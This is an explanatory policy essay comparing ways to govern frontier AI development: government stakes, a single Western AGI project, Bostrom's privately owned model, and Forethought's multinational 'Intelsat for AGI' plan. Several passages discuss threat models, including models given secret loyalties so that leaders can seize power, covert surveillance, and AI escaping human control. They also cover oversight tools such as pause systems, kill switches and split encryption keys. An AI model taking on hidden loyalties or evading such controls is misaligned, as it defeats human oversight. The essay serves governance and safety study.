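A president who wanted to avoid Congress might use the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies accept defence contracts ahead of other orders, and allocate scarce materials and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how this could create a monopoly without any change of ownership. The government would claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model.

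She thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but notes that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Before controlling a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. A president could plausibly say this about AI chips, but it would be harder to show that national defence required nearly all of them.

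In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them to their owners. Congress let the Defense Production Act's separate power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

### Ownership, control and shares

People use "nationalisation" for several arrangements that give the government very different powers.

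| | Who owns the laboratory | What the government decides | Are rivals shut out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The state | Everything | Only if the law also bans private projects |
| Soft nationalisation | Private investors | Much of what the laboratory builds and who gets it | Not usually |
| Public shareholding | Private investors and the state | Little, if the state's shares carry no votes | No |

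The US government has extensive control over defence companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It is their main customer, decides which employees may see classified information, restricts what the companies share with foreigners and stations its own staff in their factories, as Bostrom describes.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation usually starts with subsidies, equity stakes and security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. This definition is too broad to be very useful here, because a company with a government shareholder can still refuse the government's requests, and its competitors can still train models.

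### The Intel stake and plans for the laboratories

In August 2025 the government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no seats on the board. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI equity plan*, puts the cost at $11.1 billion, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, puts it at $8.9 billion. The lower figure is the price of the shares, and the higher one includes $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. The government paid with subsidies that Congress had approved earlier, so it didn't have to ask for new money. By June 2026 Intel's value had risen fivefold, according to the Reuters columnist Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*

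That success made similar stakes in AI laboratories more attractive. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a public fund hold 50% of each big AI company, so that the public would have a say in the technology and the workers it affects would share in the profits. He also wants seats on the companies' boards (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that each leading laboratory give the government a 5% stake, which Moon reports would require Congress to act. President Trump called the general idea "very interesting", and officials held early talks with several companies, though reportedly not with Anthropic.

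Ackerman would go further, to full state ownership, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects government control altogether. Dolan sets out more practical concerns that stakes might deter private investors, politicise decisions about AI and leave taxpayers with losses.

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates also has a conflict of interest, which grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a safety review would delay a model and cut a hypothetical $100 billion from a laboratory's value. By ordering the review, the government would lose $5 billion if it held a 5% stake and $50 billion if it held 50%. A stake in only one laboratory could be worse, because the government would then profit from restricting that laboratory's rivals. If the government had owned part of OpenAI in June 2026, its order against Anthropic would have looked much more suspicious. Altman's plan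 for equal stakes in every leading laboratory would reduce this problem.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare centralising Western AGI development with leaving it to several projects. They define centralising as merging the American developers or closing all but the leading one. They call the paper a rough research note, and their conclusions are tentative.

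The first argument for a single project is that it would remove most of the pressure to race within the United States, where a company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to a competitor. But regulation could also reduce this pressure, and competition has some good effects. Companies look for faults in one another's models, and may publish safety research to appear more responsible.

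The effect on China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, and pooling the laboratories' computing power might produce one. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 allow a rough calculation, in millions of H100 equivalents:

- All five leading laboratories: 1.7 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 6.1
- Compared with OpenAI alone: 6.1 ÷ 1.7 = 3.6 times as much

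American compute has been roughly tripling every year, so pooling it in a single project would provide a gain equivalent to about 14 months of growth. The gain would be smaller if the project had to keep serving the laboratories' existing customers. Bureaucracy might also reduce it, and China might merge its own projects or try to blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

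Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and it might employ more people than the companies it replaced, which would give spies more chances to recruit someone. Hadshar and Davidson therefore can't say whether theft would become less likely overall. Instead of creating a single project, the government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

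Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitor, it would have less reason to sell its best models, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing. It would also work more closely with the president than any of several companies could. Its leaders could more easily give its models *secret loyalties*, hidden tendencies to serve a small group, and might then use those models to seize power.

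Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably harmful, mainly for this reason. They say they could change their minds if several companies proved impossible to secure or regulate, or if someone designed a single project with convincing limits on its power. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%.

They also reject the argument that one project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue equally and both make money. A leader that improved its own AI very quickly might still pull far ahead. To prevent this, the government could require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best model.

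### The critics' replies

The paper drew long replies on the forum LessWrong, under *Should there be just one western AGI project?* One critic compared training an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each project has a 5% chance of a disaster, and the chances are independent, then five projects have this chance of at least one:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

A defender of the paper replied that a single careful laboratory could also help everyone, for example by finding a reliable safety method and sharing it. The critic doubted that companies would give away such valuable knowledge. The calculation also counts projects when it should probably count risky models, since one project that trained five of them would take the risk as many times as five projects that trained one each.

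The critic made a similar argument about theft. If a thief has a 50% chance of robbing one central project, and a 33% chance at each of three separate companies, then the chance of at least one success against the three is:

1 − 0.67³ = 70%

Three companies would be as safe as the single project only if each kept the thief's chance of success down to about 21%. The difference is smaller if the companies share weaknesses, because the thief then tends to succeed or fail against all of them together. One of the paper's authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and expected that the government could protect two to five projects from most state attackers.

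John Wentworth, another critic, thought a single project would greatly slow progress. He pointed to nuclear fusion, where he believed research stalled after governments concentrated their money on one design. Others replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. Someone who fears AGI may welcome a slower project, and a single project would also be easier to stop because fewer people would have to agree.

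In a later exchange, a defender of the paper had become more worried about racing. They still preferred two projects to one, but also preferred two to six. Comparing different numbers of projects is probably a better way to frame the question than choosing between one project and an open market. A second project provides a comparison and another place for staff to work, but a sixth mostly adds pressure to race.

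### The Pre-Training Project

One commenter in the same discussion proposed combining a central developer with competing sellers. A *Pre-Training Project* would train the base model, test it for catastrophic risks and do only the further training that this work required. The law would forbid the project to do anything else. At least six private companies would adapt the model for customers and sell access to it. Iowa's liquor trade has a similar structure, with a state wholesaler and private shops.

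The central body could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and no other American developer would be racing it. But it would have the most capable model in the country on its servers, and the proposal lets it build AI agents to do research. A ban on selling products would not stop its leaders from using those agents secretly, so the project would need close monitoring, as the commenter acknowledges.

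The licence would have to settle how the companies pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $12 billion to train and six companies share the cost equally, at $2 billion each. A small company could not afford that. If the six companies sold 3,000 trillion tokens in total, a charge of $4 per million tokens would also raise $12 billion, and a company with 5% of the sales would pay $600 million. With a per-token charge, though, the project would make a loss if sales fell short, so it might need money from Congress.

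Congress would also have to decide which companies qualify for a license. The safest rule is probably to accept every company that meets published standards and let those turned down appeal to an independent body. If officials could choose licensees freely, they could reward political friends, which was Altman's complaint about the government picking OpenAI's customers.

The hardest question is who should hold the model weights. If the project and six licensed companies each held a copy, a thief would have seven places to attack. If the project kept the only copy and let the companies adapt it remotely, theft would be harder, but the project might see the companies' data and could cut off their access at any time. A sealed server at each company would be a compromise, if engineers could build one that withstood a state attacker.

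The companies would compete by training the model further, so the licence would have to permit this. Further training can weaken safeguards, so the licence would also have to specify which changes require a new safety test and who carries it out. It would probably also forbid companies from distilling the model into their own base model.

Finally, the licence would need rules for revoking it. A company that lost access at 90 minutes' notice, as Anthropic's customers did in June, could go bankrupt before any court heard its case. The project could be allowed to suspend a licence for a few days in an emergency, but be required to give written reasons and persuade a judge before making the suspension permanent. The project could cut off access to a model it hosts immediately, but if a licensee held the weights itself, the project would have no reliable way to confirm that it had deleted every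 copy.

### Safeguards inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government project:

- Staff report dangerous abilities to its leaders quickly, and have a protected way to object.
- Staff and leaders can stop training in an emergency.
- A board of technical experts has legal authority over the main decisions.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the work.
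- A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and plans for crises, including an internal power grab.
- Researchers develop ways to verify international agreements on AI.
- The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out research for the project.

The pause system is the most detailed. Any technical employee could ask a designated colleague to stop a training run immediately. The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause, and extending it would require approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. Letting any technical employee request a pause makes sabotage easier, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval to extend it would limit the damage.

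The board would have to approve each major stage by a supermajority, including the start of training and any use of the model inside the project. Before each vote, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. She doubts that anyone can yet produce such evidence for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects long pauses. Pauses would be easier for a single project than for a company, because no American competitor could overtake it.

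These features protect better against accidents than against abuse of power. A careful board can refuse to approve an unsafe model, but even a perfectly safe model would obey a corrupt leader. The board's independence would depend largely on who could dismiss its members.

### Bostrom's case for private companies

Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies, which would sell shares worldwide and which governments would regulate in the usual way. He argues that corporate law and property rights are older and more reliable than anything Congress could create for AGI. Foreign investors, possibly including rival governments, would also have less reason to race or sabotage companies they partly owned. The United States could still block dangerous products, but would promise not to seize the companies.

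He also claims that this would be fairer than nationalisation, which would leave out the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

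That comparison probably makes his plan look better than it is, because founders and early investors own far more of an AI company than of the stock market as a whole. A LessWrong commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected to rewarding them this way. The commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and by 2025 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $170 billion.

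Votes could be even more unequal than profits. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and a special class, which could go to founders, carries 1,000. If only 1% of the shares belonged to that class, they would have 91% of the votes:

(1 × 1,000) ÷ (1 × 1,000 + 99 × 1) = 91%

He stresses that the numbers are illustrative and that both profits and votes should be spread widely. Still, a company could meet most of his description while leaving control with a few people.

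Bostrom suggests making the company hard to seize by putting data centres abroad and giving foreign governments a shared power to shut down the American ones. This would protect investors from a greedy president, but it would also make it harder for an honest president to take control of a company that was breaking the law. He accepts that any model is imperfect, and that very fast progress could require much closer government involvement.

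### If the leaders misused it

Suppose the head of a single government project, with the president's approval, secretly used its model to spy on political opponents. A court could order this to stop, but only if someone sued. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to be watching them. The government can also ask judges to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Courts would therefore be much better at protecting a company that knew it had lost its licence than a citizen who didn't know about the spying.

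Congress could hold hearings, cut the project's budget or remove the president, but to use these powers well it would have to know what the project was doing. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed. Truman did not learn of it while he was vice-president. The committee that later oversaw atomic energy had a legal right to information, and a law creating an AI project could include the same right. The law should also send licence income to the Treasury, because a budget cut would have little effect on a project that could fund itself.

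Employees are the most likely to notice misuse, but their legal protection is uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers official channels for dissent. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but this is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Employees could also resign, but that might end their careers in the field because no other American laboratory would be doing the same work.

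Rival companies can now test one another's models and publish what they find. A single project would end that, unless licensees held the weights of its model and could search them for secret loyalties. Keeping the only copy of the weights in one place would protect them from theft but would also prevent outside inspection. Open-weight models developed abroad would still provide some comparison, though their developers could not examine the American model.

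Automation would weaken the staff most of all. A leader who needs a thousand engineers has to worry about how many would refuse an illegal order, but a leader whose AI does their work can dismiss those who object. Bostrom warns that AGI could also automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which would make coups easier because they have always needed many people to cooperate. Some staff, such as those who run the power supply and guard the buildings, would keep their leverage for longer, but they would know less about what the model was doing.

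Congress could replace some of this lost leverage before automation went that far. Under Bostrom's shared shutdown, several foreign governments hold keys, and the data centres run only while enough of those governments keep sending approval. A court, each chamber of Congress and the project's board could hold keys under the same design. It would work only if the project's leaders could not alter the chips that check the keys, and if the keyholders had enough information to know when to withhold approval.

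## The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal for a multinational monopoly

The most detailed plan for a multinational AI monopoly is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and eight other governments would jointly found a single project to build AGI, so that foreign governments as well as American courts and committees could restrain it. Forethought modeled the plan on the early satellite consortium Intelsat. It calls the plan a work in progress, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems safe.

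### Nine founders and one project

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip supply chain depends on. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Any other country, including China and Taiwan, could buy shares later, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

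The project would hire one or more existing laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI closer, which Forethought accepts because it would also give the project a lead big enough to pause at dangerous moments.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project, though the draft treaty in the plan's appendix lets a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not "meaningfully automate AI R&D". About 290,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need 100 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, so today the threshold would affect only the largest developers.

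The exception reflects an idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that a project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. The exception would be hard to apply because a model that writes software well is also useful for AI research, and writing software is one of the main reasons customers buy these models. A strict inspector would therefore ban many ordinary products, while a lenient one would let rivals build most of what the monopoly was meant to keep to itself.

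### Who would win a vote

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Countries "in good standing", which have stopped training frontier models, would share 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages.

The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Major decisions include which laboratory gets the contract, what rules the model must follow, when to deploy it, whether to release its weights and whether a country is in good standing. The budget and the start of a training run are not listed, though a safety policy for development would need two-thirds of the votes.

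The United States may be closer to two-thirds of the votes than its 52% share suggests, because companies would have no votes, the 23% would take time to sell, and Forethought does not make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Shares that carry votes | Total | US share of the votes | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 78% | Yes |
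| Founders' shares and the 10% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes, just |
| Founders' shares and the 23%, if countries buy it all | 90 | 58% | No |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | No |

The United States would fall below two-thirds of the votes only once countries other than the founders held more than 11% of the voting equity. Until then, the only real check on it would be the need for the consent of six founders. The draft treaty omits that consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but because amending the treaty is a major decision, the United States could rewrite it alone on the first day.

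If the condition stays in, the United States needs five partners. The other four Five Eyes countries and any one of the four chip countries would be enough, while the chip countries could block a decision by voting together. The founders' combined 67% is just above two-thirds, so they could overrule everyone else if they all agreed, even after the project had sold every share.

Forethought does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. If they divided it in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would get about 0.2% of the total, too little for a seat on the board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. New Zealand's consent to a major decision would still count as much as Japan's.

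### Terms for countries that stay out

A non-member country in good standing would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that trained frontier models without permission, or attacked a member, would lose all AI-related trade.

The profit share would probably be small. Suppose the project makes $1 trillion a year and 190 countries are in good standing. Half of their 10% goes to each country equally and half by population. A country with 100 million of the world's 8 billion people would receive:

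- Equal part: 5% ÷ 190 = 0.026%
- Population part: 5% × (100 million ÷ 8 billion) = 0.063%
- Total: 0.089% of $1 trillion = about $890 million, or $9 a person

Access to the models would be worth much more than that, but the draft treaty lets only members buy frontier chips (H100s or better). Read literally, that is stricter than current American export rules are for most of the world. A government outside the project would depend on the project's servers and could not run a large model of its own.

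The promise about sovereignty matters most and is the hardest to enforce. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first AGI project could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. Outsiders could then do little if the project broke that promise.

Partly for this reason, Forethought wants the first terms to be temporary, with permanent ones to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft treaty has no fallback if the members can't agree on permanent terms. The American lead might also still be growing when those talks begin, which wasn't the case with Intelsat.

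### Six keys out of nine

Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights so that nobody can use them unless six of the nine founders agree, if this proves technically feasible. It suggests *secret sharing*, a method that splits the decryption key.

A smaller case shows how this works. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it:

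- First person: (1, 10)
- Second person: (2, 13)
- Third person: (3, 16)

Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

For six of nine, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line:

y = 7 + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵

The dealer chooses a to e at random and gives each founder one point. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve. With five points, there is still a curve that fits every possible key, so five founders who pool their points know no more about the key than one does. (Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that stops a share from giving any hint.)

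Any six of the nine founders could together unlock a copy of the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States, so its partners could unlock the weights without it even though it would have a veto over major decisions. American negotiators would probably object. The designers could satisfy them by splitting the key in two, giving one half to the United States and sharing the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five of them could recover it.

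This protects a model in storage much better than a model in use. A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so the project would have to keep them decrypted for months to serve customers. A government that seized the building during that time could copy them. The company that trained the model would also have had a working copy before the founders could encrypt it. Some chips can keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which helps against a hacker but less against a state that can take the machine apart.

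Split custody also cannot stop the project's managers from misusing a model that the founders have agreed to unlock. It would work best for a finished model the founders had judged too dangerous to deploy.

### Who could press the kill switch

The project would put half its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory after building AGI, its partners could turn them off. This partly makes up for the limits of encryption, because stolen weights are useless without chips to run them.

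But American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a copied model could run on their machines unless the switches covered those too. Whoever controlled the building might also block a shutdown command by cutting a cable. Expiring chip licences would be harder to defeat because they don't need a command.

It is also unclear whether one leader could press the switch alone. Suppose each of the nine has a 5% chance a year of using it wrongly, by mistake or to win a trade dispute (an invented figure). If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is:

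1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

If six leaders had to agree to a shutdown, wrongful shutdowns would be rare, but the United States and any three allies could block a justified one. Forethought suspects the United States would reject kill switches altogether. Its milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own, but the American share would then keep running even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

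### MAGIC and a European laboratory

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), went further, calling for a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Every country could join. Members would order cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold a thousand times lower than the one in Forethought's draft treaty. About 750 H100s could pass that limit in six weeks, so it would now apply to many ordinary companies.

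MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that putting all the research in one place might slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

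In 2023 TIME presented MAGIC as a possible "CERN for AI". CERN is a European particle physics laboratory that a group of states runs together, and it has never had the power to stop others from building particle accelerators. The label "CERN for AI" covers very different ideas, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five of them.

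The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory closer to the original CERN, launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg founded the non-profit, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. EFAI will work on areas such as simulation and models of the physical world.

| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | EFAI |
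|---|---|---|---|
| Can others train frontier models? | Above 10²⁷ operations, only with approval | Not above 10²⁴ operations | Yes |
| Who can join? | Nine founders, then any country that buys shares | Any country that signs the treaty | Seven European states, then others |
| Who gets the models? | Members and countries in good standing, mainly through hosted access | Signatories share the benefits, starting with scientific results | Not settled |

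The seven governments are considering giving EFAI 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running constantly. If they were as fast as H100s, EFAI would have less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. A laboratory of that size can't control the frontier, but it was much easier to start than a monopoly would have been, because no company had to give anything up.

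Some opponents of superintelligence would reject an exemption for any official project. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a complete prohibition on the grounds that nobody knows how to keep control of AI systems far more capable than people. If that is right, a government consortium would be safer than a company only because it would face less competition and could more easily stop.

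### What leaders said in 2026

In October, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that a CERN-style merger was one of three possible outcomes, according to accounts of a report in The Information. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes a consortium that would combine the leading laboratories' research and supply frontier models to participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but seemed to prefer an international inspectorate like the IAEA, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. In the third outcome, which he called terrible, one company would become strong enough to shut out all the others.

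Other proposals from AI leaders would not require their companies to merge. Hassabis himself spent the summer promoting a more modest plan for an independent, industry-funded body to test models before release, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). At the UN Security Council in September, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that no single company or country should dominate AI, but Amodei asked for common testing standards, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. In late November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

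Governments have mostly asked for inspection too. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution to set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included three of Forethought's proposed founders (Australia, Canada and Germany) but not the United States, Britain, France or China, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

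Canada came closest to supporting joint development. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure, democratic technology as well as govern it.

### Leaks and slow decisions

Forethought concedes that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. The Five Eyes countries have long shared intelligence, but the other four founders are outside that arrangement. Hausenloy and colleagues sensibly suggest letting many countries join the ban on outside training while limiting the research to a few people. A founder can vote on the weights without seeing them. Contractors may be a bigger risk than governments, since Urenco lost its centrifuge designs through a subcontractor's employee.

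The plan limits delay by giving foreign partners a say in only a few decisions and letting the United States run everything else. But deployment is one of those decisions, so every important release might need the approval of six governments, whereas laboratories now release models every few months. Forethought's draft has no equivalent of Intelsat's 60-day rule for breaking a deadlock. Such a deadline would speed up releases, but it would also weaken the partners' main check on Washington.

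### What would China get?

China could join as an investor, but even if it bought the entire 23%, it could not block a decision that the founders supported. To join, it would have to give up independent frontier training while Chinese companies were only months behind the leaders. Stalin rejected a comparable bargain in 1946, when he was much further behind. The threat of losing AI-related trade is also weaker against China than against most countries, because the United States already restricts its access to the best chips and Beijing has rejected some of them.

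Forethought accepts that excluding China could lead to a race or a conflict, but thinks a UN-led project would be less feasible and would concede too much to authoritarian governments. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. This is some reason to prefer a democratic coalition, but citizens' survey answers are weak evidence of how their governments would vote in the project.

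### Would Washington join, and would it stay?

The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors paid in proportion to their shares, and the 10% for countries in good standing were free, the United States would pay about $580 billion, the other eight founders together $167 billion, and later investors the rest.

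The United States' partners could also apply pressure by withholding chipmaking machines, closing their markets to American AI or starting a rival project. Such threats would be more useful before the project began than after it succeeded. If the United States took over a finished AGI, a Dutch ban on exporting ASML's machines would limit the chips it could make later, but its existing chips would keep working.

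Forethought replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so few concessions from Washington. But this also means the plan does little to restrain Washington, and an American negotiator would most want to remove the restraints that matter: the six-founder rule, the shared key and the kill switches.

For now the politics look unfavourable. President Trump said the United States "rejects" global arrangements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His administration's shutdown of Fable in June also gave allies a reason to distrust any system that Washington runs day to day. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that if frontier AI is as important as it seems and America stays this volatile, a country that wants to be independent needs its own frontier model. Leicht still prefers deals that tie the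 American industry to its allies, if such deals can be made to last.

Forethought thinks a joint project would become much more likely if American leaders came to believe that AI might soon improve itself very rapidly. They would then have more reason to share costs and to fear what excluded countries might do, but also more reason to keep the result for themselves.
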